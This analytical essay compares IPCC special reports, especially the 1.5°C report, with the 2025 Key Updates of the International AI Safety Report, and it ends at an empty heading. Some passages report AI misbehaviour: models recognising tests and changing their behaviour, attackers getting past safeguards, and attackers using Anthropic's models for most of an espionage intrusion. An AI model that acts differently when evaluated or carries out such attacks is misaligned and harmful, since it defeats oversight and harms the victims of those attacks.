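# IPCC special reports and the Key Updates of the International AI Safety Report

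## Why scientific assessments publish reports between their main editions

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts review and weigh existing research for governments, without doing new research themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the best-known producer of such reports. The International AI Safety Report is a younger counterpart for artificial intelligence. Chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it reviews each year what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage them.

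The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report series both have large main reports, with smaller ones published in between. The IPCC's smaller reports are called special reports, and the most famous is the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming (SR1.5). The AI series has Key Updates, two of which appeared in October and November 2025. This similarity could be used to argue that Key Updates should work for AI because special reports worked for climate. The strength of that argument depends a lot on what special reports are for and how the IPCC makes them.

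### How the IPCC works

The IPCC's members are 195 governments (IPCC, 2024). Their representatives meet in plenary at least once a year and, according to the IPCC, decide by consensus on the budget and on each report's outline and approval. They also elect a Bureau of scientists, which picks authors from the experts that governments and observer organisations nominate. Hundreds of authors work unpaid on each assessment.

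The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. Each group writes its own volume, and a synthesis report completes the assessment cycle, the period in which the IPCC produces one full set of main reports. *Reports*, Livingston's book chapter on the IPCC's publications, gives dates for all six cycles so far. The second took five years, the next two took six each, the fifth took seven, and the sixth ran from 2014 to 2023. The volumes have also grown. The physical science report had around 400 pages in 1990 and more than 1,500 in 2021.

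Nearly every IPCC report goes through the same steps. Governments approve an outline. Authors write a first draft, which outside experts review, and then a second, which both experts and governments review. After further revision, governments comment once more on the summary for policymakers, which is about thirty pages long. At the final plenary, they go through the summary with the authors and approve it line by line. They "accept" the longer full report as a whole, without approving each line.

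A special report takes this same route. It covers one topic and is published within an assessment cycle, in addition to the main volumes. Livingston counts fourteen of them up to 2023. The first was written because countries ratified the UN climate convention sooner than expected, so the convention's first conference was going to meet before the IPCC's second assessment, due in late 1995, was ready. The negotiators pressed for something earlier. The IPCC agreed in June 1993 and finished the report by late 1994, a production time (the time from the decision to write a report to its publication) of under eighteen months. A report on land use and forestry, which negotiators needed to put the Kyoto Protocol into practice, took just under two years from their request in June 1998.

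From the mid-1990s, the IPCC could also issue "technical papers", though it has produced none since 2008. These papers are quick to produce because they draw only on existing IPCC reports and skip the search for new literature. They therefore leave out anything that has happened since the last report, which is usually what the people requesting them want to know.

Special reports have become less of an emergency measure. Rules that the IPCC adopted in 2003 give the main assessments priority over them. When the IPCC planned its sixth cycle, it chose special reports from 31 proposals, including the Paris climate conference's request for a report on 1.5°C. It did not choose a report on cities, but in April 2016 governments promised one for the following cycle. That cycle could begin only after the sixth ended with its synthesis report in March 2023, according to Ouranos' *Understanding the IPCC*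 (2026). Work on the cities report therefore had to wait about seven years, a long delay for a report meant to be timely.

### The complaint about slowness

Complaints about the length of the cycle grew louder around the fifth assessment, whose four parts came out between September 2013 and October 2014. Some came from scientists who had helped write it. "A blockbuster every six years is no longer really helpful," the Oxford climate scientist Myles Allen told Reuters in the week when governments met to approve the first part. *Reforms urged to make UN climate reports shorter, more focused*, Doyle's September 2013 Reuters story quoting Allen, reported similar views among governments. The United States wanted more special reports, and Italy saw no automatic need for another big volume on the physical science.

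Scientific American's October 2013 editorial, *The IPCC Has to Move Faster to Remain Relevant*, said the IPCC's new assessment was already out of date when it was published. It proposed replacing the major assessments with frequent reports on single subjects, such as sea-level rise or crop yields, based on science that was months rather than years old. It also argued that governments reluctant to act can use a forthcoming major report as a reason to wait. The editorial acknowledged that volunteers with day jobs could not keep up this pace, and called for a permanent agency with its own staff.

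Evidence age (the time between the newest evidence that a report uses and the report's publication) was a smaller problem than the editors made it sound. They wrote that the IPCC stops considering new results a year or even two before an assessment comes out. For the volume then in the news, however, Doyle gives a cut-off of mid-March 2013 for peer-reviewed literature, about six months before publication. One of the editors' examples of missing science, a November 2012 study of thawing permafrost, predates that cut-off, so the deadline may not be why the volume omitted it.

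The larger problem is how long a report has to stay in use after publication. The atmospheric scientist Katharine Hayhoe pointed out in Inside Climate News' *Has the UN Climate Assessment Process Become Obsolete?* (September 2017) that research on ice sheets and on the causes of extreme weather had changed greatly since the fifth assessment's deadline. That research would have to wait for the next IPCC assessment, then due in 2022. Hayhoe wanted the IPCC to revise chapters and figures one at a time, as the science changed.

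Johan Rockström, director of the Stockholm Resilience Center, took a milder position in Doyle's 2013 story. He supported the global cycle and wanted frequent updates to complement it. Doyle's reporting suggests that this compromise would protect the findings' broad acceptance in climate negotiations, which they have because governments as well as scientists approve the assessments.

David Griggs of Monash University, who had been involved in three IPCC assessments, raised the problem of workload in an April 2014 comment in *Nature*, described in Scientific American's *Do U.N. Climate Change Reports Need to Change?* The last three physical science reports, all produced by volunteers, had grown from 410 pages to 881 to 1,535. Griggs proposed limiting main reports to 1,000 pages and publishing them only every ten years, with brief reports on fast-moving areas of science in between. Because a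 ten-year interval would leave the main reports further behind the research, the plan works only if the brief reports are good enough to fill the gap.

In April 2022, Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, made a narrower proposal. The next full assessment was not due until 2028, too late to correct course in a decade that mattered for the Paris goals. According to Climate Home News' *Leading scientists pitch for annual IPCC reports*, she wanted yearly figures for established indicators, such as global mean temperature, the remaining carbon budget and the cost of renewable energy, rather than a full report every year. The IPCC could publish these figures without a comprehensive review of the literature. Scientists already updated some of them every year, but she called the process "chaotic", and it got less press than the IPCC does. Part of her aim was therefore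 to put the IPCC's name on the numbers, which would require a mandate from its member states.

The IPCC had by then considered the editors' remedy and rejected it. Jim Skea, who co-chaired the working group on mitigation, told Inside Climate News that in 2015 the panel discussed replacing the sixth assessment with a larger number of special reports. Many countries objected, especially developing countries, which have less capacity to produce comprehensive reviews of their own. Governments eventually ordered both a full assessment and three special reports, which did not reduce the workload. Jonathan Lynn, then the IPCC's head of communications, did not see how to fit the IPCC's repeated rounds of drafting, comment and review into smaller or continuous assessments, and none of the reformers quoted here really answers that objection.

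### The International AI Safety Report and its Key Updates

The AI assessment began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The UK government's one-page *'State of the Science' Report* (2023) sets out the terms. Bengio would chair, and the report would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations. The participating countries would provide members for an Expert Advisory Panel, and Britain would provide the secretariat.

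An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024, and the first full edition (Bengio, 2025), which drew on 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025. Writing had stopped on 5 December 2024, just under eight weeks before publication. That gap is very short by IPCC standards, but it was still too long, because during those weeks OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. It did much better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front explaining that, on one of the tests, o3 had made a breakthrough that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. Readers should therefore bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the report's risk assessments were written.

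Nine months later the team published the First Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Bengio writes in the foreword that AI is moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes over months and sometimes weeks, so the team would publish shorter, focused Key Updates between full editions. The team's press release, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025), repeats this explanation. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion piece by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl from the same day, gives the example of "reasoning models", which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In January 2025 these were a recent development with uncertain implications, and by October millions of people used them daily.

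The foreword to the Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) also refers to a rapidly changing environment and to timely decisions. The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026 with a narrower scope. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out topics such as bias, privacy and copyright. Bengio's team considered a yearly publication too slow for AI, whereas Le Quéré had asked for one to speed up climate assessment.

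### Who makes the comparison

People connected with the AI report have compared it with the IPCC from the start. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), published in July, before the AI Safety Summit, offers the IPCC as one possible model for a commission on frontier AI. That October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed an expert panel inspired by the IPCC (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He named the same inspiration at the summit a week later (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Bengio's blog post about the interim version, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, also calls the report inspired by the IPCC, and the UK government's announcement of the first full edition, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, uses the same phrase.

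All of these statements concern the report as a whole, and none mentions special reports. The opinion piece and the forewords to the two Key Updates do not mention the IPCC. The comparison between Key Updates and special reports therefore comes from an observer. It may still be a good comparison, but it is not evidence that Bengio's team took the format from the IPCC. The pace of AI is enough to explain why the team wanted that format.

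### The argument from precedent

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Full assessments lag behind the subject they cover.
2. Special reports eased this lag for climate science.
3. Key Updates resemble special reports in the ways that matter.
4. So Key Updates can be both timely and credible.

The lag itself is hard to dispute. The o3 episode establishes it for AI even with an evidence age of eight weeks.

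The claim about climate is weaker. The IPCC published special reports on renewable energy in 2011 and on extreme weather in 2012, yet the strongest complaints about slowness came in 2013. Le Quéré's proposal came after three more special reports. But several of the critics wanted more special reports, which suggests they saw some value in the existing ones. Most likely, a special report updates one topic at one moment and leaves the rest of the field as it was.

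The analogy depends mostly on what "in the ways that matter" means. The First Key Update is closer to what Rockström asked for than to a special report, since it revises the previous edition across AI capabilities and several kinds of risk. The Second covers only risk management, so it fits the analogy better. The analogy is harder to support on credibility. A special report has the same standing as a main IPCC report because it goes through the same rounds of review and line-by-line approval, which also make it slow. The AI report's Expert Advisory Panel comments on drafts but doesn't approve them, so a Key Update avoids that delay but lacks that source of trust. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl promise timely evidence with the full report's high standards, expert input and international backing. The IPCC's experience supports the hope that a body can publish between its main editions without losing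 its standing, but even its first special report, written to a deadline, took more than a year.

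## The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming

SR1.5 is a good test of the claim that special reports sped up climate assessment. It originated in the Paris Agreement of December 2015, in which governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, as small island states had urged for years. At the time, researchers knew little about which risks the lower limit would avoid or how the world could stay within it, according to *48th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC-48)* (2018), the International Institute for Sustainable Development's detailed record of the meeting that approved SR1.5.

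The Paris decision therefore invited the IPCC to report on the subject in 2018, in time for a meeting that December in Katowice, Poland. Governments would take stock of their collective efforts there, ahead of a 2020 deadline for new or updated national pledges.

### How long it took

Most of the dates below come from the official web page for the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*, as SR1.5 is formally called.

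| Step | Date | Months before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Paris decision invites the report | December 2015 | almost 34 |
| IPCC accepts the invitation | April 2016 | almost 30 |
| Scoping meeting drafts an outline | August 2016 | about 25½ |
| Governments approve the outline | October 2016 | just under 24 |
| Nominations for authors close | December 2016 | almost 22 |
| Experts review the first draft | 31 July to 24 September 2017 | 14 (from the start of the review) |
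| Experts and governments review the second draft | 8 January to 25 February 2018 | 9 (from the start of the review) |
| Cut-off for new literature | 15 May 2018 | under 5 |
| Final draft for government comment | 4 June 2018 | 4 |
| Governments approve the summary in Incheon, South Korea | 6 October 2018 | 0 |

The report took about two and a half years to produce, counting from April 2016. IISD gives a figure of 18 months, but it counts from the lead authors' first meeting and leaves out the year the IPCC spent planning the report and choosing the authors.

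Two and a half years was quick by the IPCC's current standards. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, the climate news site's account of a January 2024 meeting, a planning paper that governments discussed there put the usual time at three to three and a half years for a special report and four years for a main volume. The IPCC agreed to produce two other special reports, on land and on the ocean and frozen regions, at the same April 2016 session as SR1.5, and each took about 40 months. The IPCC's earliest special reports took less time than any of these.

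The larger gain came from answering the 1.5°C question before the rest of the sixth assessment. The main volumes of that assessment appeared in August 2021, February 2022 and April 2022. Without SR1.5, governments would have waited roughly three more years for the IPCC's full view of the 1.5°C limit, and would have gone to Katowice without it.

The IPCC did not cut back the review for this report. Experts had eight weeks to review the first draft, and experts and governments had seven for the second. IPCC (2018), the press release for the launch, reports 12,895 comments on the first draft, 25,476 on the second and 3,630 on the final government draft, a total of 42,001. It also gives the often-quoted figure of 91 authors from 40 countries, but 17 of them were review editors, who check that the authors deal properly with the comments. The other 74 wrote the chapters, with help from 133 contributing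 authors, and there were about 570 comments for each of the 74. The report cites more than 6,000 references.

Some of the waiting was also useful, because a report finished in 2016 would have had much less research to draw on. The authors had worried at first that they would find too little literature to assess, and the volume of new research surprised them. There were still gaps in 2018, and IISD blames the tight timetable for thin coverage of how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. At the approval meeting, an author explained that SR1.5 had not assessed past changes in drought because studies specific to half a degree of warming were lacking.

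### Line-by-line approval

In Incheon, more than 500 participants from over 130 countries spent six days approving the summary for policymakers line by line, including all of the last night. For each part, the scientists chairing the session presented a headline statement, and delegates worked through the paragraphs beneath it before returning to the headline. Difficult passages went to smaller groups, which looked for wording that both delegates and authors could accept.

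The authors can refuse a change if the underlying chapters do not support it. Bolivia, for example, wanted to add indigenous peoples to a list of groups whose contributions needed strengthening, and an author replied that the literature did not support the statement. Delegates can also catch weaknesses. China questioned a "high confidence" rating because only a few studies supported the claim, and the authors lowered the rating to medium.

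One dispute was about countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement, known as nationally determined contributions. The draft summary referred to the gap between these pledges and a 1.5°C limit. Saudi Arabia, supported by Egypt, objected that the pledges were outside the report's mandate and that some were conditional on outside support. Many other countries replied that both the mandate and the science required the comparison. The authors proposed describing the pledges without using the official term, but two countries rejected this wording because readers could still tell what it meant.

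By Saturday, the last day, the text no longer named the pledges but still mentioned the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Ecuador opposed even that mention, while France, Belgium and several island states wanted the pledges named again. Skea, the mitigation co-chair, then turned to a rule that delegates had to look up. It requires the IPCC to explain differing views when consensus fails and to record them on request. Saudi Arabia and Egypt had their objections recorded, and the text was approved. It still states that current "nationally-stated mitigation ambitions" submitted under the Paris Agreement would not limit warming to 1.5°C.

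Other passages lost more, including a paragraph on energy investment. An earlier version described spending on fossil fuel extraction and conversion falling by about 25% over two decades, while investment in low-carbon technology and efficiency doubled. Delegates and authors removed both figures in a side group. Gaining governments' trust in the summary therefore means losing some content as well as taking time, although IISD judged that the urgent message still came through.

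### Findings and effects

The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming estimated that human activity had already warmed the planet by about 1°C and that, at the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. Its most striking results compared 1.5°C of warming with 2°C. Coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean would have an ice-free summer about once a century at 1.5°C and at least once a decade at 2°C.

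Keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no temporary overshoot would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, with removals from the air balancing any remaining emissions. For 2°C, emissions would have to fall by about 20% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2075. Skea said that limiting warming to 1.5°C was possible "within the laws of chemistry and physics" but would take unprecedented changes.

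Approving the summary did not commit governments to any of this. In Incheon, the United States delegate said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Two months later in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the climate conference "welcome" SR1.5 and wanted only to "note" it. Governments had asked for the report, but the conference's final decision welcomed only the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to make use of it.

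SR1.5's role in the spread of net-zero targets is harder to establish. The clearest documented link is in Britain. A week after the report's publication, ministers asked the government's statutory climate advisers to reconsider the country's long-term target in light of it. In May 2019 the advisers recommended a target of net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June.

In other cases the report may have preceded a climate target without causing it, and some targets came before the report. Sweden passed a law in 2017 requiring net zero by 2045, and the Paris Agreement had already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. European Union leaders asked for a long-term climate strategy in March 2018, before SR1.5 was published, although the European Commission cited the report when it proposed climate neutrality by 2050 that November. Many governments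 and companies later chose the same date. SR1.5 gave them an authoritative number to cite, which plausibly mattered a good deal, but the school strikes that began in August 2018 and the falling cost of renewable energy also encouraged such targets.

### Did the request steer the science?

SR1.5's effect on research is better documented than its effect on targets. IISD sees the surge of studies on 1.5°C as a reminder of the IPCC's power to drive research. That power is also a ground for criticism, because if governments can choose a temperature limit in a negotiation and have scientists reorganise their work around it, politics is shaping what scientists learn.

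The concern is strongest for emission pathways, which come from computer models that combine the economy, energy use and the climate. *Back to basics for the IPCC* (Slade, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Cointe and colleagues that the need to produce scenarios for IPCC assessments has largely driven how these modellers work. When governments ask for routes to 1.5°C, modellers will look for them. Every route in SR1.5 with little or no overshoot relied on removing between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century. A reader could take the existence of such routes as evidence that they are practical.

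The report's summary guards against that reading by saying that removing several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide faces multiple limits on feasibility and sustainability. The IPCC also widened the question it had received to include sustainable development and poverty. Debra Roberts, a co-chair of the working group on impacts, acknowledged that one chapter went "over and above" the invitation. The request clearly influenced which question scientists worked on, but it is much less clear that it influenced their answer, which several governments disliked enough to contest sentence by sentence.

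### The workload

The practical objection has better evidence. Slade and colleagues worked in the units that supported the authors throughout the sixth cycle. They write that producing three main volumes, three special reports, a methodology report and a synthesis pushed the IPCC and its authors "to breaking point". They also quote the working groups' co-chairs, who warned that a significant number of authors would not take part again or would not recommend it. The authors are volunteers, so the IPCC cannot simply absorb such losses.

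There is little evidence that the special reports delayed the main ones, though critics sometimes say they did. In October 2018, with all three special reports already in its plan, the IPCC expected the main volumes in 2021 and the synthesis in the first half of 2022. The first volume met that schedule and the other two missed it by a few months, but the synthesis did not appear until March 2023. Slade and colleagues say the COVID-19 pandemic made processes take longer, and they attribute part of the synthesis report's delay to disputes over who should count as an author. The IPCC might have planned earlier dates if it had not taken on the special reports, but this is conjecture.

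The exhaustion may have come from producing the sixth cycle's special reports on top of a full assessment, rather than from the format. The planning paper from January 2024 also considered replacing the main volumes with about four special reports, and it rated undue stress on authors under that option as low. The drawback was that four topics could not cover the literature comprehensively. Slade and colleagues also suggest that long main volumes risk losing policy relevance compared with focused special reports. But they see a limit to how quickly any report can be produced as long as governments require two eight-week periods to review it.

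### One special report in the seventh cycle

When governments met in Istanbul in January 2024 to plan the seventh cycle, nearly all of them wanted the traditional volumes. Members had proposed 28 topics for special reports and similar products, and the most popular were tipping points, adaptation, and loss and damage. Skea had said soon after his election as the IPCC's chair, "over my dead body will we see lots and lots of special reports." The governments ended up with only the report on cities, which they had already promised in 2016.

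The main concern at the meeting was the "global stocktake", the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which next concludes in late 2028. Skea told Carbon Brief that the IPCC could either write a second special report in time for the stocktake and publish the main volumes later, or drop the special report and produce all three main volumes quickly. Governments leaned towards the faster volumes. Céline Guivarch, an author in the sixth cycle, called the decision on special reports "a very concerning sign", because special reports provide faster assessments and span the working groups. Lisa Schipper, another author, would have preferred a series of special reports that gave countries continuous input before 2029.

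Governments then failed to agree on the faster timetable. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, describes two camps. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, and argue that haste would weaken the science, overload reviewers and keep some countries from taking part. One observer in Istanbul thought the resistance there was politically motivated. The complaint about capacity is still serious, given the strain the sixth cycle put on its authors.

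In October 2026, talks in Addis Ababa ended without a timetable, as the previous five had. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, lists the four schedules still under consideration. Two would complete the volumes by September or October 2028, and two would run into 2029. Bomzan points out that the IPCC selected authors only in August 2025, which leaves them about three years at most, and that the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Even on the fastest schedules, only the volume on physical science would be finished before that phase ends. The other two would be ready for the stocktake's political conclusion at the end of the year.

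Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed a budget for 2027 at a resumed online session in December 2026, but postponed the timetable decision to their March meeting in Singapore. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports Skea's earlier warning that governments would have to decide before the end of 2026 for everything to be published by the end of 2028. If Skea was right, the stocktake will now have neither a second special report nor a complete set of main volumes.

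The cities report is further along. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), which covers the March 2026 meeting in Bangkok, notes that experts reviewed the first draft between October and December 2025. But the report was still unpublished, more than ten years after governments promised it, when the working group on impacts advertised a session called *What to Expect from the Upcoming IPCC Cities Report* for the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya.

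The Paris decision named a year for SR1.5, and the IPCC accepted it before any author began work, an advantage the seventh cycle lacks. Because the date was settled, the IPCC could answer one specific question in time for a specific meeting and still keep every round of review. Setting the date in advance works when governments know two or three years ahead what they will need to decide.

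## How current the two Key Updates were

SR1.5 took a long time to produce but was still timely, because it reached governments before a scheduled meeting. The Key Updates should therefore be judged on whether they arrived before decisions they could inform, as well as on production time and the age of their evidence. They did well on evidence age and probably on production time, but much less well on arriving before such decisions.

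### What the Updates reported

The First Key Update came out on 15 October 2025 and covered AI capabilities and their implications for several risks. It reported steep improvement on tests. By August 2025, the best models correctly answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote across over 100 subjects. Models from early 2024 had answered less than 5%. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software engineering problems, top models solved over 60%, compared with about 40% in late 2024 and almost none at the start of 2024. AI systems could also complete some coding tasks that take a person more than two hours, succeeding half of the time. A year earlier, they had that success rate on tasks that take a person 18 minutes.

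Bengio and the writing team also reported much weaker results from realistic work. In a simulation of a small software firm, the best AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own, finished 30% of 175 tasks. The best model succeeded at only 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. Evidence on productivity was mixed. In large workplace experiments, software developers completed 26% more tasks with AI assistance, but in a controlled study, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used it.

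The finding most directly relevant to policy was that three developers had released models with extra safeguards against helping people make biological weapons, as a precaution and without firm evidence that the models were dangerous. Anthropic could not rule out that further testing of Claude Opus 4 would reveal capabilities that call for the company's stricter protections. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would help novices make such weapons. Google DeepMind judged that the technical knowledge in Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was an early warning sign.

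The Second Key Update followed on 25 November 2025 and covered what developers and governments were doing about the risks. By then, at least 12 companies had published or announced a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a policy on how a company will test and control its most capable models. That was more than double the number at the start of the year. Many measures in these frameworks are voluntary, and Bengio cites a study showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing their models against theft.

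Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the leading closed models. Safeguards had improved, but skilled attackers with ten tries still got past them about half the time. Governments had begun to write rules for general-purpose AI, but most dated from 2025, and it was too early to say whether they worked. Publishing a report every few months makes it possible to cover new policies quickly, but their results take longer to appear.

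### The calendar

The table gives the dates of all four publications and the age of their newest evidence. That age runs from the stated cut-off for the full editions, and from the newest clearly dated research paper in the reference list for the Key Updates. The Key Updates' newest evidence may therefore be more recent than the table shows.

| Publication | Date | Days since the previous one | Newest evidence | Evidence age |
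|---|---|---|---|---|
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | – | 5 December 2024 | just under 8 weeks |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 259 | September 2025 | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 41 | start of November 2025 | about 3½ weeks |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | 70 | end of November 2025 | just over 9 weeks |

The two full editions were published 370 days apart, and both Key Updates came out in the last third of that gap. Even spacing would have put them at about 1 June and 3 October. Instead, readers got nothing new for eight and a half months, then both updates and the second full edition within 16 weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and AI models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, but no Key Update could cover either development until October.

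According to the First Key Update, the length of coding task that AI can complete half of the time grew from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which means it doubled about every four and a half months or faster. At that rate, it almost quadrupled during the 259 days before the update. In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a slower doubling time of about seven months for software tasks, but even then the length would have more than doubled. At these two rates, a figure that is six weeks old on publication day is about 13 to 20% too low. The 259-day gap before the First Key Update therefore mattered far more than any delay in publishing it.

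Production time is harder to determine because neither Update gives the date work began. If the team started after the January 2025 edition, the First took less than nine months and the Second less than ten, at most about a third of the time SR1.5 needed. The Updates are also much shorter than SR1.5, and the Second has about 17 pages before its references. The Second shows at least one sign of haste, as its reference for China's AI Safety Governance Framework leads to a Californian law.

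### How old the evidence was

The evidence in the Key Updates was newer at publication than the evidence in either full edition. The February 2026 edition came out ten weeks after the Second Key Update, but its evidence was only about four weeks newer. So the Second Key Update had probably already given readers most of the full edition's information on risk management.

A report's newest source can make it look more current than it is, however. The statement that open-weight models "now" lag by less than a year rests on a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI and on Stanford University's annual AI Index for 2025. Readers in November 2025 were therefore getting a description of the present based partly on evidence from 2024.

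The First Key Update's SWE-bench figure, "over 60%", also looks old, but different test conditions probably explain most of the gap between it and the scores developers had announced. OpenAI announced 74.9% for GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025, and Anthropic announced 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, 16 days before the update came out. The update took its figure from Epoch AI, which runs the models itself under a common set-up. Developers choose the tools and settings that suit their own models, and OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have come too late for the update, but GPT-5 had been out for more than two months.

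Epoch AI's figures allow a fair comparison between models, while the developers' figures are closer to what a model can do when engineers have set everything up well. A policymaker who wanted to know how capable AI had become also needed the developers' higher figures, with their source noted.

Comparing the October and February publications can mislead in a similar way. The First Key Update gives a task length of over two hours, and Bengio and colleagues give about half an hour in the 2026 edition. The figures differ because the October one is for tasks that AI completes half of the time and the February one is for tasks that it completes reliably, not because AI had got worse. Short reports in a series are easier to use if they keep to one measure.

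### The November espionage campaign

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025 is a test of how well the series kept up with news. Anthropic reported that attackers had used its models to do 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points.

Four weeks before Anthropic's report, the First Key Update had described significant weaknesses in AI systems' ability to carry out full attacks without human guidance, and had called collaboration between people and AI the main near-term threat. Anthropic's report did not contradict that, since people still made the key decisions, but it showed that people's share of the work could be very small.

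The Second Key Update came out 12 days after Anthropic's report and does not mention it. The series first mentioned the campaign in the February 2026 edition, 82 days after Anthropic disclosed it. Twelve days may have been too short to add and check new material in a nearly finished document. The division by topic probably mattered too, because the First Key Update covered cyberattacks and the Second referred readers back to it for risks.

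Neither explanation is fully satisfying. The Second Key Update discusses how developers monitor their systems for misuse, so the campaign would have fitted there. Bengio had also added a note about o3, a late development, to the first full edition, and a similar paragraph would have been enough here. Without one, the Second Key Update had the same limitation as a single-topic IPCC special report.

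### Which decisions the Updates could have served

In the press release for the First Key Update, carried by PR Newswire, Bengio called it a "bridge" to the full report due before the AI Impact Summit in India. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* quotes a similar aim, to give decision-makers timely updates before that report. Bengio did not tie either Update to a specific decision. The summit itself had the 2026 edition to draw on, and according to the press release in Vietnam Investment Review (2026), the edition's findings would inform the discussions there later in February.

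The best argument for the First Key Update is that it helped officials prepare for the summit, which is a real but vague benefit. They would have needed to settle much of the agenda before February, and the October document gave them newer evidence than the January 2025 edition.

The natural audience for the Second Key Update was legislators deciding whether to require safety frameworks. The Update came too late to inform the year's most important American decision on that subject. Eight weeks before it appeared, on 29 September 2025, California's governor signed a law requiring large AI developers to publish such frameworks. The European Union had published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July. The Update appeared before New York's governor signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December, but that seems to have been luck, since nothing in the Update suggests that the team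 had New York in mind.

Bengio has since helped produce an assessment with a clearer target, the first report of a United Nations panel on AI that he co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel released it on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its release just before that meeting is closer to what made SR1.5 timely than anything about the Key Updates.

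### How the findings have aged

The SWE-bench result became outdated fastest. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that in February 2026, four months after the First Key Update, OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer useful. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Bengio's team had warned readers about the first of these faults. The First Key Update cites an analysis that found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and the benchmark's problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. This suggested that models had memorised some of the answers, so a careful reader in October 2025 had a reason to distrust the 60% figure. The February 2026 edition still used the benchmark to chart progress, and OpenAI abandoned it that same month.

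By February 2026, the First Key Update's statement about models that recognise tests was also out of date and understated the problem, although it was fair when published in October 2025. The evidence then was a small number of studies, mostly in laboratories, in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that this had become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

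The Second Key Update's claim about open-weight models still seems correct. In December 2026, the best of them are still some months behind the leading closed models. The risk from open-weight models can grow even if this lag stays constant, because the models keep getting more capable.

Safeguards have to keep up with that growth, and the Second Key Update described those for open-weight models as immature. Filtering harmful topics out of the training data looked promising, but it was hard to be sure that all the harmful material had been removed.

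Of these three statements, one relied on a measure that soon failed, one became out of date, and one stayed accurate while its implications changed. An interim report on AI seems to need revision within months, much as the full editions do, which favours a regular series over an occasional one.

### Whether the series continued

The Key Updates do not appear to have become a regular series. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' pages on them, *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025), describe them as the first and second "of 2 key updates" since January 2025. The department last revised both pages on 1 June 2026, four months after the second full edition. There is no public sign of a third Key Update by early December.

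If the team had kept to its 2025 calendar, the next two Key Updates would have come out around 20 October and 30 November 2026. By 5 December 2026, 305 days had passed since the last full edition, longer than the 259-day wait for the First Key Update. The 2026 edition's evidence stops at the end of November 2025, so it is now a year old. The UN panel's July report covers some of the same ground and may have taken up time Bengio would otherwise have spent on a Key Update, though he has not said so. That report is broader, with sections on the economy, human rights and culture, and does not directly replace a short update on the most capable models.

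## How credible the two Key Updates were

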